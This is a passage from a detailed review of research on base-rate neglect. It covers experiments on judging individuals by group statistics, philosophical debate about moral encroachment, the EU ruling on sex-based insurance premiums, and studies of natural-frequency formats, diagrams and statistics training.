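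*When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (Ferreira, Soro and colleagues, 2022) tested the objection more directly by making the larger number irrelevant. One problem described a study of 996 women and 4 men, but added that equal numbers of women and men were interviewed in the first week and that Jo was one of the people interviewed that week. The prior odds that Jo is a man are then 1 to 1, so only the description matters. Many people still chose women, the larger group in the study as a whole.

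| Experiment | Participants | Chose the larger group when its size mattered | Chose the larger group when its size was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 46% | 26% |
| 2 | 116 | 74% | 51% |
| 3 | 86 | 64% | 32% |
| 4 | 64 | 62% | 38% |

This is another case of base-rate intrusion, the error people made when they let a doctor's sex affect their estimate of the chance of an invitation. People who used base rates more when the base rates were relevant also tended to use them more when they were irrelevant, with correlations from .46 to .71. An answer that matches the base rate is therefore poor evidence that someone understands why base rates matter.

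Participants distinguished to some extent between relevant and irrelevant base rates, choosing the larger group less often when its size was irrelevant. In the fourth experiment, a relevant base rate that opposed the stereotyped answer lowered confidence in that answer by 1.1 points on a nine-point scale, whereas an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.5. Some of the doubt that researchers have treated as a sense of probability may therefore be a reaction to a conspicuous number.

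### Remaining disagreements

People often gave base-rate answers under time pressure, which is evidence against the strictest dual-process account, in which base rates matter only after slow thought. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys argues against assuming that only deliberation can produce some answers. But an experiment that tracked people's mouse cursors as they chose under time pressure supported the older view. Descriptions affected the early movements and interfered with the use of base rates, while base rates interfered with the use of descriptions only rarely and later.

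Researchers also disagree about how often people fail to notice the conflict. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, propose a model with three stages. One or more intuitive answers come to mind, the person may or may not notice a conflict between them, and noticing one leads to deliberation. The person may then reject the first answer or merely find reasons to keep it. In his thesis on the model, Pennycook reports that people sometimes fail to notice the conflict, and argues that bias can arise from this failure or from the later deliberation. A prompt to think could help people who had missed the base rate, but might lead others to defend the answer they already preferred.

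Some people may not know the rule at all. Yang and colleagues gave their students three problems with uninformative descriptions, such as dark hair, so only the group sizes could guide the answer. Only 25 of the 63 students chose the larger group all three times. The researchers treated one correct answer out of three as enough to show basic knowledge of the rule, but someone who guessed every time would meet that standard seven times in eight.

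## Should group statistics count in judging an individual?

In most of the experiments so far, a departure from Bayes' rule counts as an error. But someone who knows the rule may still refuse to let a person's sex or race affect a judgment, because they think that would be unfair. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the judgment is for, and on whether moral considerations should influence what people believe as well as what they do.

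### A judgment that people make and condemn

Cao and colleagues told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Of these, 93% said the two were equally likely and 7% chose the man. All of them then read that "person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated this statement, on average, 2.1 for fairness, 2.3 for accuracy and 2.4 for intelligence.

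But other participants favoured the man when asked for probabilities. They imagined the two hospital colleagues, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and learned that one of them had performed surgery. On average, they put the man's chance of being the doctor at 86.4% if he had performed it, and the woman's at 78.0% if she had. The researchers also calculated what each participant should have answered, given that participant's own prior odds and likelihood ratio.

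In a further experiment, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first judged how likely it was that a man, or a woman, who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. After some unrelated trivia questions, they answered the original question about surgery and rated person X.

| Evidence | Source of the figure | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed surgery | Bayes' rule | 87.7% | 72.2% | 15.5 points |
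| Performed surgery | Participants' answers | 86.4% | 78.0% | 8.4 points |
| Talked to air traffic control | Bayes' rule | 94.0% | 63.1% | 30.9 points |
| Talked to air traffic control | Participants' answers | 89.7% | 67.8% | 21.9 points |

Participants' answers were close to the calculated figures, but in both experiments their answers for the man and the woman differed less than their own beliefs implied. If anything, they gave sex too little weight, whereas Rasinski, Crocker and Hastie had found that people gave it slightly too much.

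After making these estimates, 79% of the 348 participants still said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. Their average rating of X's statement was 3.3, milder than in the first experiment, probably because the earlier questions had reminded them of the base rates. Even the harshest critics, who gave X the lowest rating on every scale, rated a man who had talked to air traffic control as more likely to be the pilot than a woman who had (about 92% versus 81%).

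Each participant estimated the probability for only one person after learning what that person had done, so nobody gave different probabilities for a man and a woman who had done the same thing. However, all of them had first said how likely the man and the woman were to be the pilot. Cao and colleagues calculate that 71% used the base rates for men and women in their own estimates but not when choosing a statement about the surgeons.

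Some participants may have had a better reason to disagree with X. Up to about 40% of those who judged the surgeons' probabilities thought that nurses never perform surgery, which makes "equally likely" the right answer. But this leaves about 60%, and 81% had thought beforehand that the man was more likely to be the doctor. If these two beliefs are unrelated, about half the participants in the first experiment (0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49) should have said that the man was more likely, but 7% did.

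Participants also acted on their disapproval in another experiment, where they received 30 cents and could give any part of it to X. They gave an average of 4 cents if X had said the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 10 cents if X had said the two were equally likely. The disapproval also appeared when X said "8 percentage points more likely", so it did not come from the vagueness of "more likely", which might suggest a large gap.

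Criticism of X almost vanished for some other professions. When the man and the woman had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and their ratings of X were close to neutral. The size of the base rate cannot fully explain this, since about two thirds of both butchers and doctors are men. Cao and colleagues suggest that norms of equality are stronger for high-status professions. People who objected to every use of group statistics would have objected to the statement about butchers too.

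### Whether the disapproval is reasonable

A sexist and a feminist statistician could both say that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Participants did not know which kind of person X was, so Cao and colleagues suggest that their disapproval may itself follow Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people are sexist and that 4 of those 10 would make X's statement, while 3 of the other 90 would make it for statistical reasons. Someone who makes the statement then has a 4 in 7 chance (57%) of being sexist, compared with 10% for a person chosen at random. On this reading, participants were not hypocrites, because they used one base rate to judge the surgeons and another to judge X. But they still judged X partly by what is common in a group, which is what they disliked X doing to the woman.

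There is some evidence that support for judging individuals by racial stereotypes is linked to prejudice rather than to a general preference for using statistics. *The Motives Underlying Stereotype-Based Discrimination Against Members of Stigmatized Groups* (Uhlmann, Brescoll and Machery, 2010) reports a survey of 109 American adults about "Bayesian racism", the belief that it is rational to discriminate against individuals on the basis of stereotypes about their race. People who held this belief more strongly tended to feel less positively about Black Americans (a correlation of −.45) and to approve more of some groups dominating others (.55). They were also slightly less favourable to using statistics in decisions generally (−.19).

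In a second survey, 86% of students at elite American universities rejected the idea that employers should adjust for grade inflation at such universities. Students who endorsed racial discrimination based on group statistics were no more willing than others to accept this use of statistics against themselves. So for many people, an appeal to group statistics probably does reflect prejudice more than respect for evidence.

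But a correlation of −.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in feelings, so many people who endorse such statements are not especially prejudiced. The questionnaire also covered policing and avoiding people for one's own safety, whereas X only compared two probabilities. And suspecting X of sexism cannot justify the low rating for accuracy, because a speaker's motives don't affect whether a statement is accurate.

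Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reported the same inconsistency in a stronger form. When one session contained both the probability task and the ratings of X, the median ratings were 2 for GPT-4o and 1, the lowest possible, for Claude, compared with 3 to 4 for people. Both models also rated X harshly when the profession was butcher, firefighter or construction worker. But the models are harder to accuse of inconsistency than people are, because in at least 99% of trials they estimated that exactly zero nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule then gives a man and a woman who have performed surgery the same 100% chance of being the doctor, so X's statement is wrong. Both models are older versions (from August 2024 and February 2025),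 and the results may not hold for current ones.

### Forbidden base rates

Cao and colleagues connect their findings with earlier research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who used the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that would make a judgment more accurate but that some people find offensive. In an experiment Tetlock's team published in 2000, 199 students read about an insurance executive who had to decide whether to insure homes in six towns, and at what price. Each year, fires or break-ins damaged 10% of the houses in three towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some students also learned that 85% of the people in the riskier towns were Black and 85% of those in the safer towns were White.

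The students rated how strongly they agreed that the company should charge the same price everywhere, on a scale from 1 to 9. Students with liberal views on race who had learned that the riskier towns were mostly Black averaged 6.6. The next highest average was 4.9, from moderates who had learned the same thing.

In another experiment, students set the price of fire insurance for a home in a high-risk part of a city. The company needed to charge $1,000 there to make a fair profit, or $430 if it charged everyone in the city the same. After setting a price, some students learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk area. Of the 52 liberals, 27 then lowered their price, as did 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. The average reduction was $190 among liberals and $22 among everyone else. Nobody had used race to set a price,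 but many liberals lowered theirs after learning that it depended on something correlated with race.

In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011), the philosopher Tamar Gendler describes these students as censoring their own thinking. This does not quite fit the first experiment, where liberals were no more likely than others to deny that the figures were accurate. They said that the company should not use the figures even if they were true and profitable to use. Someone who accepts that houses in one town burn more often, but still wants everyone to pay the same price, has decided that the base rate should not determine the price, which is different from neglecting it.

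### Whether being fair costs knowledge

Gendler argues that people who oppose racism face a dilemma in a society where race and social conditions are linked. They can either avoid learning the statistics and neglect base rates, or learn them and develop associations that they reject and have to suppress. She cites experiments by Jennifer Richeson, in which White students did worse on the Stroop task after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a White one, especially if they had shown more racial bias on an association test. Gendler concludes that living in such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". Puddifoot (2019) lists several other philosophers who have argued that people can face such a conflict.

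Gendler's main example is a 1995 incident at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner there the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. Gendler suggests that whatever the woman did wrong, she did not neglect the base rate, though Gendler adds that the case is more complicated.

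Suppose that 30 Black attendants and one Black member were in the building. The prior odds that a Black man there was an attendant were then 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. But Franklin pointed out to the woman that all the attendants were in uniform, and he was wearing a suit. If one attendant in a thousand was out of uniform, Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 0.03 to 1, a probability of about 3%. The woman gave the group statistic too much weight and ignored what she could see. Taking his suit into account would have been both more accurate and fairer, so the case does not support the dilemma between accuracy and fairness. A better test would involve a person about whom nothing is known except group membership.

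In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) describe a case with reliable statistics and deny that even this case poses a dilemma. Suppose you know nothing about the jobs women hold at universities, and then read a reliable study of 500 women who work at them. It finds that 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. Later you meet Mary, a new neighbour, who says she is about to start work at the local university. It may seem that you should put the chance that she is an assistant at 70%, even though this assumption could lead you to talk down to her.

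Babic and Johnson King reply that rationality does not require this number. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior but not which prior to start with. In their view, people may consider how bad different errors would be, morally or otherwise, when they form their beliefs. So someone who thinks it is worse to mistake a professor for an assistant than the reverse can rationally be reluctant to assume that Mary is an assistant.

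How far this reply goes depends on the amount of evidence. Babic and Johnson King explain that a prior can work like a set of imaginary earlier cases, which a person adds to the real ones. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, adds one imaginary faculty member and one imaginary assistant, which leaves the chance that Mary is on the faculty at 30%. To reach 50%, the person would need to start with at least 200 more imaginary faculty members than assistants:

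(150 + 200) / (500 + 200) = 50%

Bayes' rule allows such a prior, but it is a very strong opinion for someone who knew nothing about the subject. If the study had covered only 10 women, 3 of them on the faculty, a surplus of four imaginary faculty members would have been enough. The reply is therefore convincing when the statistics come from few people, but much less so when they come from many and clearly apply to the person being judged.

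### Whether moral stakes raise the standard of evidence

Other philosophers accept that the evidence may support an unwelcome conclusion but deny that such support always justifies believing it. Basu argues in *Radical Moral Encroachment* that the amount of evidence a belief needs can depend on the moral stakes. Philosophers call this view moral encroachment because moral considerations enter a question that many had thought was about evidence alone. On Sarah Moss's related view, as Babic and Johnson King describe it, a person has to rule out more alternatives before forming a belief on a morally charged matter.

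*The wrongs of racist beliefs* sets out a problem that partly motivates such views. Racist institutions have shaped the world, so the evidence people encounter may sometimes support a racist belief. If someone reasons correctly from that evidence, it is hard to say what is wrong with the belief. The proposed answer is that people have moral duties about what they believe, as well as a duty to follow the evidence.

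In a changed version of the Cosmos Club story, the attendants wear ordinary suits, so the woman cannot tell them from members, and the chance that Franklin is an attendant is 97%. In a trivial matter, 97% seems enough for belief. If a case holds 30 bottles of red wine and one of white, most people would believe that a bottle drawn at random was red. Moral encroachment explains why the same odds might not justify the woman in believing that Franklin is an attendant. A mistake about him would be demeaning, so she would need more evidence, such as seeing him carry coats.

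But this answer covers only outright belief. The woman could accept that she was not entitled to believe that Franklin was an attendant, still think it 97% likely, and hand him her ticket because of that estimate. If she wrongs him by making the estimate, a higher standard for belief does not remove the wrong.

Evidentialists hold that belief should follow the evidence whatever the moral stakes. Georgi Gardiner defends this position in a paper she discusses in the podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (Journal Entries, 2020). She argues that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence does not support them or because they rest on mistakes in statistical reasoning. Such mistakes include the inverse fallacy and dropping the "probably" from a conclusion that is only probable. In the changed story, the evidence supports the belief that Franklin is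 very probably an attendant, but not the belief that he *is* one.

An evidentialist can then treat fairness as a matter of how the woman should act. She can hand Franklin the ticket, or first ask whether he works there. Asking is slightly awkward whoever he is, while handing him the ticket is insulting if he is a member, which has a probability of 1 in 31. Asking is therefore better if the insult is more than 31 times as bad as the awkwardness, which it surely is. She can give the base rate its full weight in estimating whether he is a member and still have a decisive reason to ask first.

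The two sides still disagree, in a way no experiment on reasoning can settle, about a woman who asks politely while privately thinking that Franklin is almost certainly an attendant. If that thought alone wrongs him, then belief has moral limits, as Basu holds. If only the order to fetch the coat would have wronged him, people can believe what the evidence supports and need only be fair in how they act.

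Neither position implies that people should always ignore group statistics. Suppose a disease is ten times as common in one ethnic group as in others. A doctor who estimates the same risk for every patient with the same symptoms will tend to miss cases in that group. Here the moral stakes are a reason to use the statistic, because ignoring it would harm the people it describes.

### Insurance premiums for men and women

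In one European case, a court ruled out the use of a group statistic without finding it false. An EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums because of their sex in new contracts from late 2007. According to the European Commission's (2011) guidelines, however, the directive let member states permit proportionate differences if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

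The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exception, and on 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it would be invalid from 21 December 2012. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court based its ruling on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination and requires equality between men and women in all areas. Insurers objected that the price differences were supported by solid evidence about risk (JURIST, *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender*, 2011). But the exception had only ever covered differences backed by accurate statistics, so this objection did not answer the Court's point.

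Equal treatment in insurance had financial costs, some of which fell on women. If the average yearly cost of claims is €400 for women and €600 for men, and equal numbers of each buy insurance, a single premium has to be €500 to cover claims. In *Insurance*, the law firm CMS expected women, who have fewer accidents on average, to pay more for car insurance. It expected men to receive smaller pensions from annuities, which pay an income for life and had paid men more because men tend to die sooner.

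The ruling still let insurers charge people different prices. According to a summary of the Commission's guidelines on vLex, a legal database, prices can reflect other risk factors, but sex by itself may no longer be decisive. Suppose that men have more accidents solely because they drive further. An insurer that charges by distance would still collect more from men on average, but a man and a woman who drove equally far would pay the same. That price would also be accurate, and raising it because the driver is a man would be base-rate intrusion.

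## Presentation methods that make base rates easier to use

People who decide that a group statistic should count in a judgment about someone still have to combine it with what they know about that individual. Most people do this badly when the numbers are percentages. The remedy that psychologists have studied most is to present the same information as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person would meet them in experience, such as 120 of 190 people.

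### One problem in two forms

Suppose that 30% of the people in a group are engineers and the rest are lawyers. A description fits 40% of the engineers and 10% of the lawyers. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who fits it is an engineer:

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.19 = 63%

Here is the same problem in counts. Of 1,000 people, 300 are engineers and 700 are lawyers. The description fits 120 of the engineers and 70 of the lawyers, so 120 of the 190 people it fits are engineers, which is again 63%.

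With percentages, a person has to subtract to find that 70% are lawyers, multiply 30% by 40%, multiply 70% by 10%, add the two products, and divide the first product by the sum. The second version already gives the results of the subtraction and both multiplications, so the reader only has to add 120 and 70 and compare 120 with the total. The reader can ignore the 300 and the 700 because the 120 and the 70 already reflect the base rate. If there were fewer engineers, for example, the 120 would be smaller. A correct answer in this format therefore does not show that someone understands why base rates matter.

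Counts lose this advantage if the writer rescales them to a common total. Suppose the problem says that 300 of every 1,000 people are engineers and the rest are lawyers, and that the description fits 400 of every 1,000 engineers and 100 of every 1,000 lawyers. The 400 and the 100 no longer reflect how many engineers and lawyers there are, so using them directly gives 400 of 500, or 80%, the answer of someone who ignores the base rate. To reach the correct answer of 63%, the reader has to multiply each group's rate by the size of the group.

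### The first experiments

The idea comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved every problem in two of four versions. The table shows how each version would look for the engineers and lawyers, and the share of correct answers students gave to the study's 15 problems in that version.

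| Version | Engineers and lawyers in this form | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, standard | 30% are engineers; the description fits 40% of engineers and 10% of lawyers | 16% |
| Percentages, short | The description fits 19% of people; 12% of people are engineers who fit it | 28% |
| Counts, standard | 300 of 1,000 are engineers; the description fits 120 of the 300 engineers and 70 of the 700 lawyers | 46% |
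| Counts, short | The description fits 190 of 1,000 people; 120 of 1,000 are engineers who fit it | 50% |

An answer received credit only if it was exactly right, apart from rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method.

The working also shows how students reached wrong answers. Some gave the equivalent of 40%, which is the inverse fallacy, or adjusted it slightly. Others subtracted 10% from 40%. Both methods ignore the base rate, and together they produced 30% of the answers to the standard percentage version but only 13% of the answers to the standard count version. The most common mistake across all four versions was to work out or pick the equivalent of 12% and stop there, which takes account of the base rate but leaves out the lawyers who fit the description.

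In a second study, 15 students attempted 72 tasks each. They solved 11% of the tasks when the percentages described shares of a group ("1% of women have breast cancer") and 12% when they described one person's probability, so the wording made almost no difference.

### How many people still fail

Twenty years of experiments followed, and McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile them in a meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* In the version they published in 2017, people solved about 4% of problems with percentages and 24% with counts, so even with counts about three quarters of the answers were wrong.

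Results since then have varied widely. Students in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* did well even before training. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody answered correctly when given percentages. The lowest scores come from *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024), which reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults. The table also includes *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, which used only counts, and *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), a German experiment.

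| Participants | Subject of the problems | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, before training | Interpreting a test | 36% | 68% |
| German students, mostly future mathematics teachers | Heroin addiction, car accidents | 20% | 36% |
| People given prenatal test results | Medical | Almost none | Almost 30% |
| Participants in three studies of subject matter | Several subjects | Not tested | 14–17% |
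| Adults, usual wording | Medical | 0.5–3% | 1–4% |
| Adults, clearer wording | Medical | Not tested | 10–28% |

Sirota and colleagues suspected that many people never understood what the counts referred to. In the usual wording of their problem about a Down syndrome test, "such women" referred first to a group in which 12 of every 15 would test positive, and later to a different group in which 799 of every 9,985 would. The clearer wording named the group each time and introduced the 799 with "In addition to those 12 women", which hinted that the reader should add the two numbers. The correct answer was 12 of 811, or 1.5%. In one experiment, rewriting the information raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11%, and rewriting the question as well raised it to 21%. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since 87% of participants in that experiment solved an arithmetic problem.

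In the first of these experiments, counts were no better than percentages with the usual wording (1% correct with counts, 3% with percentages), but they led to different mistakes. The problem described a disease that affects 100 of 10,000 people and a test that is positive for 95 of them and for 4,950 of the others, so the correct answer is 95 of 5,045, or 1.9%. Of the 198 people who read the usual count version, at least 70 gave the base rate, 1%. They had ignored the test, which is the reverse of base-rate neglect. Their answer was close to the right figure because the test was so weak, and the same mistake would have produced a larger error with a more informative test. The median error was about 1 percentage point with counts and 53 with percentages.

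Accuracy depends on who is answering as well as on the format. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians reached the correct answer 46% of the time with counts. Sirota and colleagues cite a study in which no midwife solved a problem about Down syndrome screening stated in counts, and another in which almost 90% of students with strong number skills solved a short problem about red and green apples. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that counts helped mainly those already good with numbers. Counts are therefore a limited remedy, because they do little for the people who most need help.

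### Turning counts back into percentages

To study how people make mistakes with counts, Weber and colleagues gave 180 students two problems, one in percentages and one in counts, and asked them to write down their calculations. The students calculated with probabilities in 49% of the problems stated in counts, but turned percentages into counts in only 18% of the problems stated in percentages.

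| Form of the problem | Students calculated with | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Probabilities | 13% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |

The format students calculated in mattered far more than the format of the problem they were given. Weber and colleagues say that students who avoided counts did so out of habit, because German schools teach probability with fractions and percentages, and people who have learned a laborious method often stick to it when an easier one is available. Some students may also have felt that counts were not proper mathematics.

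However, the students chose their own method, so those who calculated with counts may have already understood the problem better. The 49% may also be higher than in most experiments, because Weber and colleagues asked for a "proportion", which can be given in either form. The usual question ends with "___ out of ___", which encourages people to answer in counts.

### Tables, trees and icons

A two-way table sets out the same counts so that a reader can find the relevant group by looking down a column:

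| | Fits the description | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Lawyers | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

A tree diagram starts with the 1,000 people, branches into 300 engineers and 700 lawyers, and then splits each branch into those who fit and those who do not. An icon array has a small symbol for each person. In an array of 100 symbols, 30 would represent engineers, with 12 marked as fitting, and 70 would represent lawyers, with 7 marked.

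*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports the meta-analysis's figures for such aids. Adding a picture raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% for problems in percentages and from 24% to 47% for problems in counts. Percentages with a picture therefore did about as well as counts alone. Counts with a picture did best, though about half the answers were still wrong.

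Which picture to use is less clear. The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* describes the results as mixed. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) reports that the best of the icon arrays compared in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (2021) was one that kept the members of each group together. Children can use icons too. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which most fourth-graders found the exact answer with the help of icons.

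Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026), in *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, compared a two-way table, Bayes' formula and a unit square, which is divided into rectangles whose areas match the sizes of the groups. The 66 students averaged 5.46 points out of 6 with the table, 5.48 with the square and 4.28 with the formula. Extra practice may account for some of the difference, because the students had first built a table and a square themselves, step by step, but had only watched a video about the formula.

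High scores can also come from diagrams that leave little to work out. Fenwick and colleagues review a study in which medical students solved between 70% and 80% of problems using elaborate tree and net diagrams, and did nearly as well with percentages as with counts. The diagrams already contained the answer, so the students only had to find the right number.

Frequency trees may also help with illusory correlation. In *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, people judged whether something was effective from figures that showed no link, and they did better with trees than with tables. Adding totals or colours to the tables did not help. The researchers suspect that the branches led people to compare one group's proportion with the other's. People who made that comparison had the weakest illusions.

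### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued from evolution that the mind should work best with counts, because people and animals learned about their surroundings one case at a time long before percentages existed. They compared testing people with percentages to entering binary numbers into a pocket calculator and concluding that it cannot do arithmetic. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people have evolved mechanisms for reasoning about probability that take frequencies as input.

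Other psychologists think counts help because they make it easier to see nested sets, which are groups contained in larger groups. The 120 engineers who fit the description are visibly part of both the 300 engineers and the 190 people who fit. On this view, anything that makes these relations clear should help, even without counts.

Both accounts correctly predict that rescaled counts will fail. With their clearer wording, Sirota and colleagues found 23% correct answers for natural frequencies and 4% for rescaled ones. Other results distinguish the accounts better. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found that people also do well when a problem describes one person's "chances" (say, 120 chances in 1,000 of being an engineer who fits the description), provided that the numbers nest in the same way. This favours nested sets, although a reader could treat such chances as counts under another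 name. The success of diagrams with percentages also favours nested sets, as do two experiments in which more lifelike icons brought no improvement. If the mind were built for counting real things, more lifelike pictures should presumably have helped.

Counts can even make a problem harder. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller and colleagues asked for the probability that two things are both true, such as that a person is an engineer and fits the description. Percentages produced more correct answers than counts in three of the five formats. A percentage table shows the answer, 12%, in a single cell, whereas a reader of the count table has to find both the 120 and the 1,000. The number of steps, rather than a general preference for counts, explains this result.

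One of the 1995 results seems to support such a preference. In both short versions, the student only has to relate two numbers (12% and 19%, or 120 and 190), yet 50% of answers were correct with counts and 28% with percentages. But the count version also asked for an answer in the form "___ out of ___", which a student could complete by copying the right two numbers. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that success depends both on the number of steps and on whether the question matches the form of the data.

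Differences between people have not settled whether success on these problems depends on an evolved process or on working out nested sets. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer reasoned that an evolved process should run automatically, whereas working out nested sets takes analytical thought. They found that people's thinking styles and abilities predicted their success, as the nested-sets account predicts. Gary Brase, who defends the evolutionary account, replies that ability may help people turn a written problem into counts in their heads.

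On balance, the evidence suggests that counts make base rates easier to use because they reduce the number of steps in the calculation and make the sets visible, rather than because people have a special faculty for counts. The two sides disagree less than their dispute suggests, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had also derived their predictions from the number of steps.

### The 1996 exchange

The dispute began when Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, made the broader claim that most of the errors Kahneman and Tversky reported do not violate probability theory, and that many disappear when the question is about frequencies. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so for them there is a correct answer to how many of 100 men like Jack are engineers, but not to how probable it is that Jack is one.

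Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this objection affected only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article. People also misjudge plain frequencies. For example, when they estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, an arbitrary number they have just seen shifts their estimate toward it. Kahneman and Tversky added that they had shown in 1983 that counts largely remove the conjunction error. However, the later Linda experiment, in which each person judged a single category, found the error with counts too.

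Gigerenzer replied that he had never said frequencies always work. His theory predicted that natural frequencies would help and relative frequencies would not. He complained that Kahneman and Tversky explained the benefit by saying that counts make the answer "transparent", and he compared this to the explanation given by Molière's doctor that opium makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing power.

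Later results support Kahneman and Tversky's claim that frequencies do not eliminate errors, since 76% of answers in the meta-analysis were still wrong. They also support Gigerenzer's claim about which frequencies help. The nested-sets account, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's tradition, has since provided much of the explanation he asked for.

His distinction between one case and many also matters in practice, because someone who knows that 120 of the 190 people who fit a description are engineers still has to apply that figure to one particular man. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite experiments by Cosmides and Tooby in which presenting information as counts helped about half as much when participants had to give the probability of a single event.

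### Problems about social groups

Most of this evidence comes from medical problems. Sirota and colleagues, the prenatal study and the research with physicians used only medical problems, and the problem about apples was abstract. Weber and colleagues, however, used problems about heroin addicts and drunk drivers, whom people might stereotype.

The 1995 experiments included several such problems. In one, 5,000 of 100,000 people are active feminists. Of these, 20 are bank tellers, as are 2,000 of the other 95,000 people, so only 20 of the 2,020 bank tellers, about 1%, are active feminists. In other problems, participants estimated how many people wearing a Rolex are pimps, or how many career-oriented students choose a course in economics. The standard percentage version had the lowest share of correct answers in all 15 problems, so the benefit of counts extended beyond medicine.

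But these problems give the stereotype as a number, stating how many members of each group have the trait, so nobody has to judge how well a person fits it. With Jack or Tom W., people had to judge this from their own image of an engineer or a computer scientist. The students who drew descriptions from an urn did judge vivid descriptions, but that experiment tested random sampling, not natural frequencies.

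To use counts for a description like Jack's, a person would have to estimate how many of 300 engineers and how many of 700 lawyers it fits. This would bring the number of lawyers to mind, but it would not correct a distorted stereotype. Someone who thought the description fitted 240 engineers and only 7 lawyers would conclude that 97% of the 247 people it fitted were engineers. If the true figures were 120 and 70, the correct answer would be 63%, so the person would be far off even though they had used the base rate correctly.

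People may also resist counts that contradict what they believe. In *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, 343 students first said how likely they thought people were to catch a cold if they slept with the window open or ate oranges every day. They then solved problems on these topics, using believable or unbelievable counts presented as text or icons. Their earlier beliefs affected their reasoning in conditions that helped them grasp the gist of the data. Beliefs about colds are probably easier to give up than beliefs about social groups, so people may resist counts that contradict a stereotype at least as much.

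## Training people to use base rates

Counts and diagrams help only when somebody has already put the numbers into that form. Training is meant to prepare people for problems stated in percentages, or for descriptions so vivid that the base rate is easy to overlook. To find out whether training works, researchers need an untrained group for comparison, a later test to see whether the gain lasts, and a test of transfer, which is improvement on tasks other than the ones people trained on. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) point out in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that most researchers have tested people only in the same session as the training.

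### Statistics courses

In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett published experiments on whether lessons in statistics improve everyday reasoning. They taught people the law of large numbers, which holds that a large sample usually resembles its population more closely than a small one. For example, a tennis player's record over 30 matches is a better guide to ability than a record over three. The lessons covered samples, populations and variability, and included demonstrations with an urn. According to Aczel and colleagues, people who had taken the lessons reasoned better about slot machines, lotteries and athletic performance.

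Fong and Nisbett later gave lessons with examples from only one of two subject areas and tested people on both. Right after the lessons, people did equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they did better in the area the examples had come from, so part of the transfer had faded.

A whole degree may help more. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study in which social-science students improved at statistical reasoning between their first and last years of college, and did so more than students of the humanities or natural sciences. Their courses are the likely reason, but students choose their own subjects, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

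These results provide little evidence about the use of base rates, because the law of large numbers concerns sample size. Someone can know that three matches are too few to judge a player and still assume that a well-spoken man from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors is a doctor.

### Turning percentages into counts

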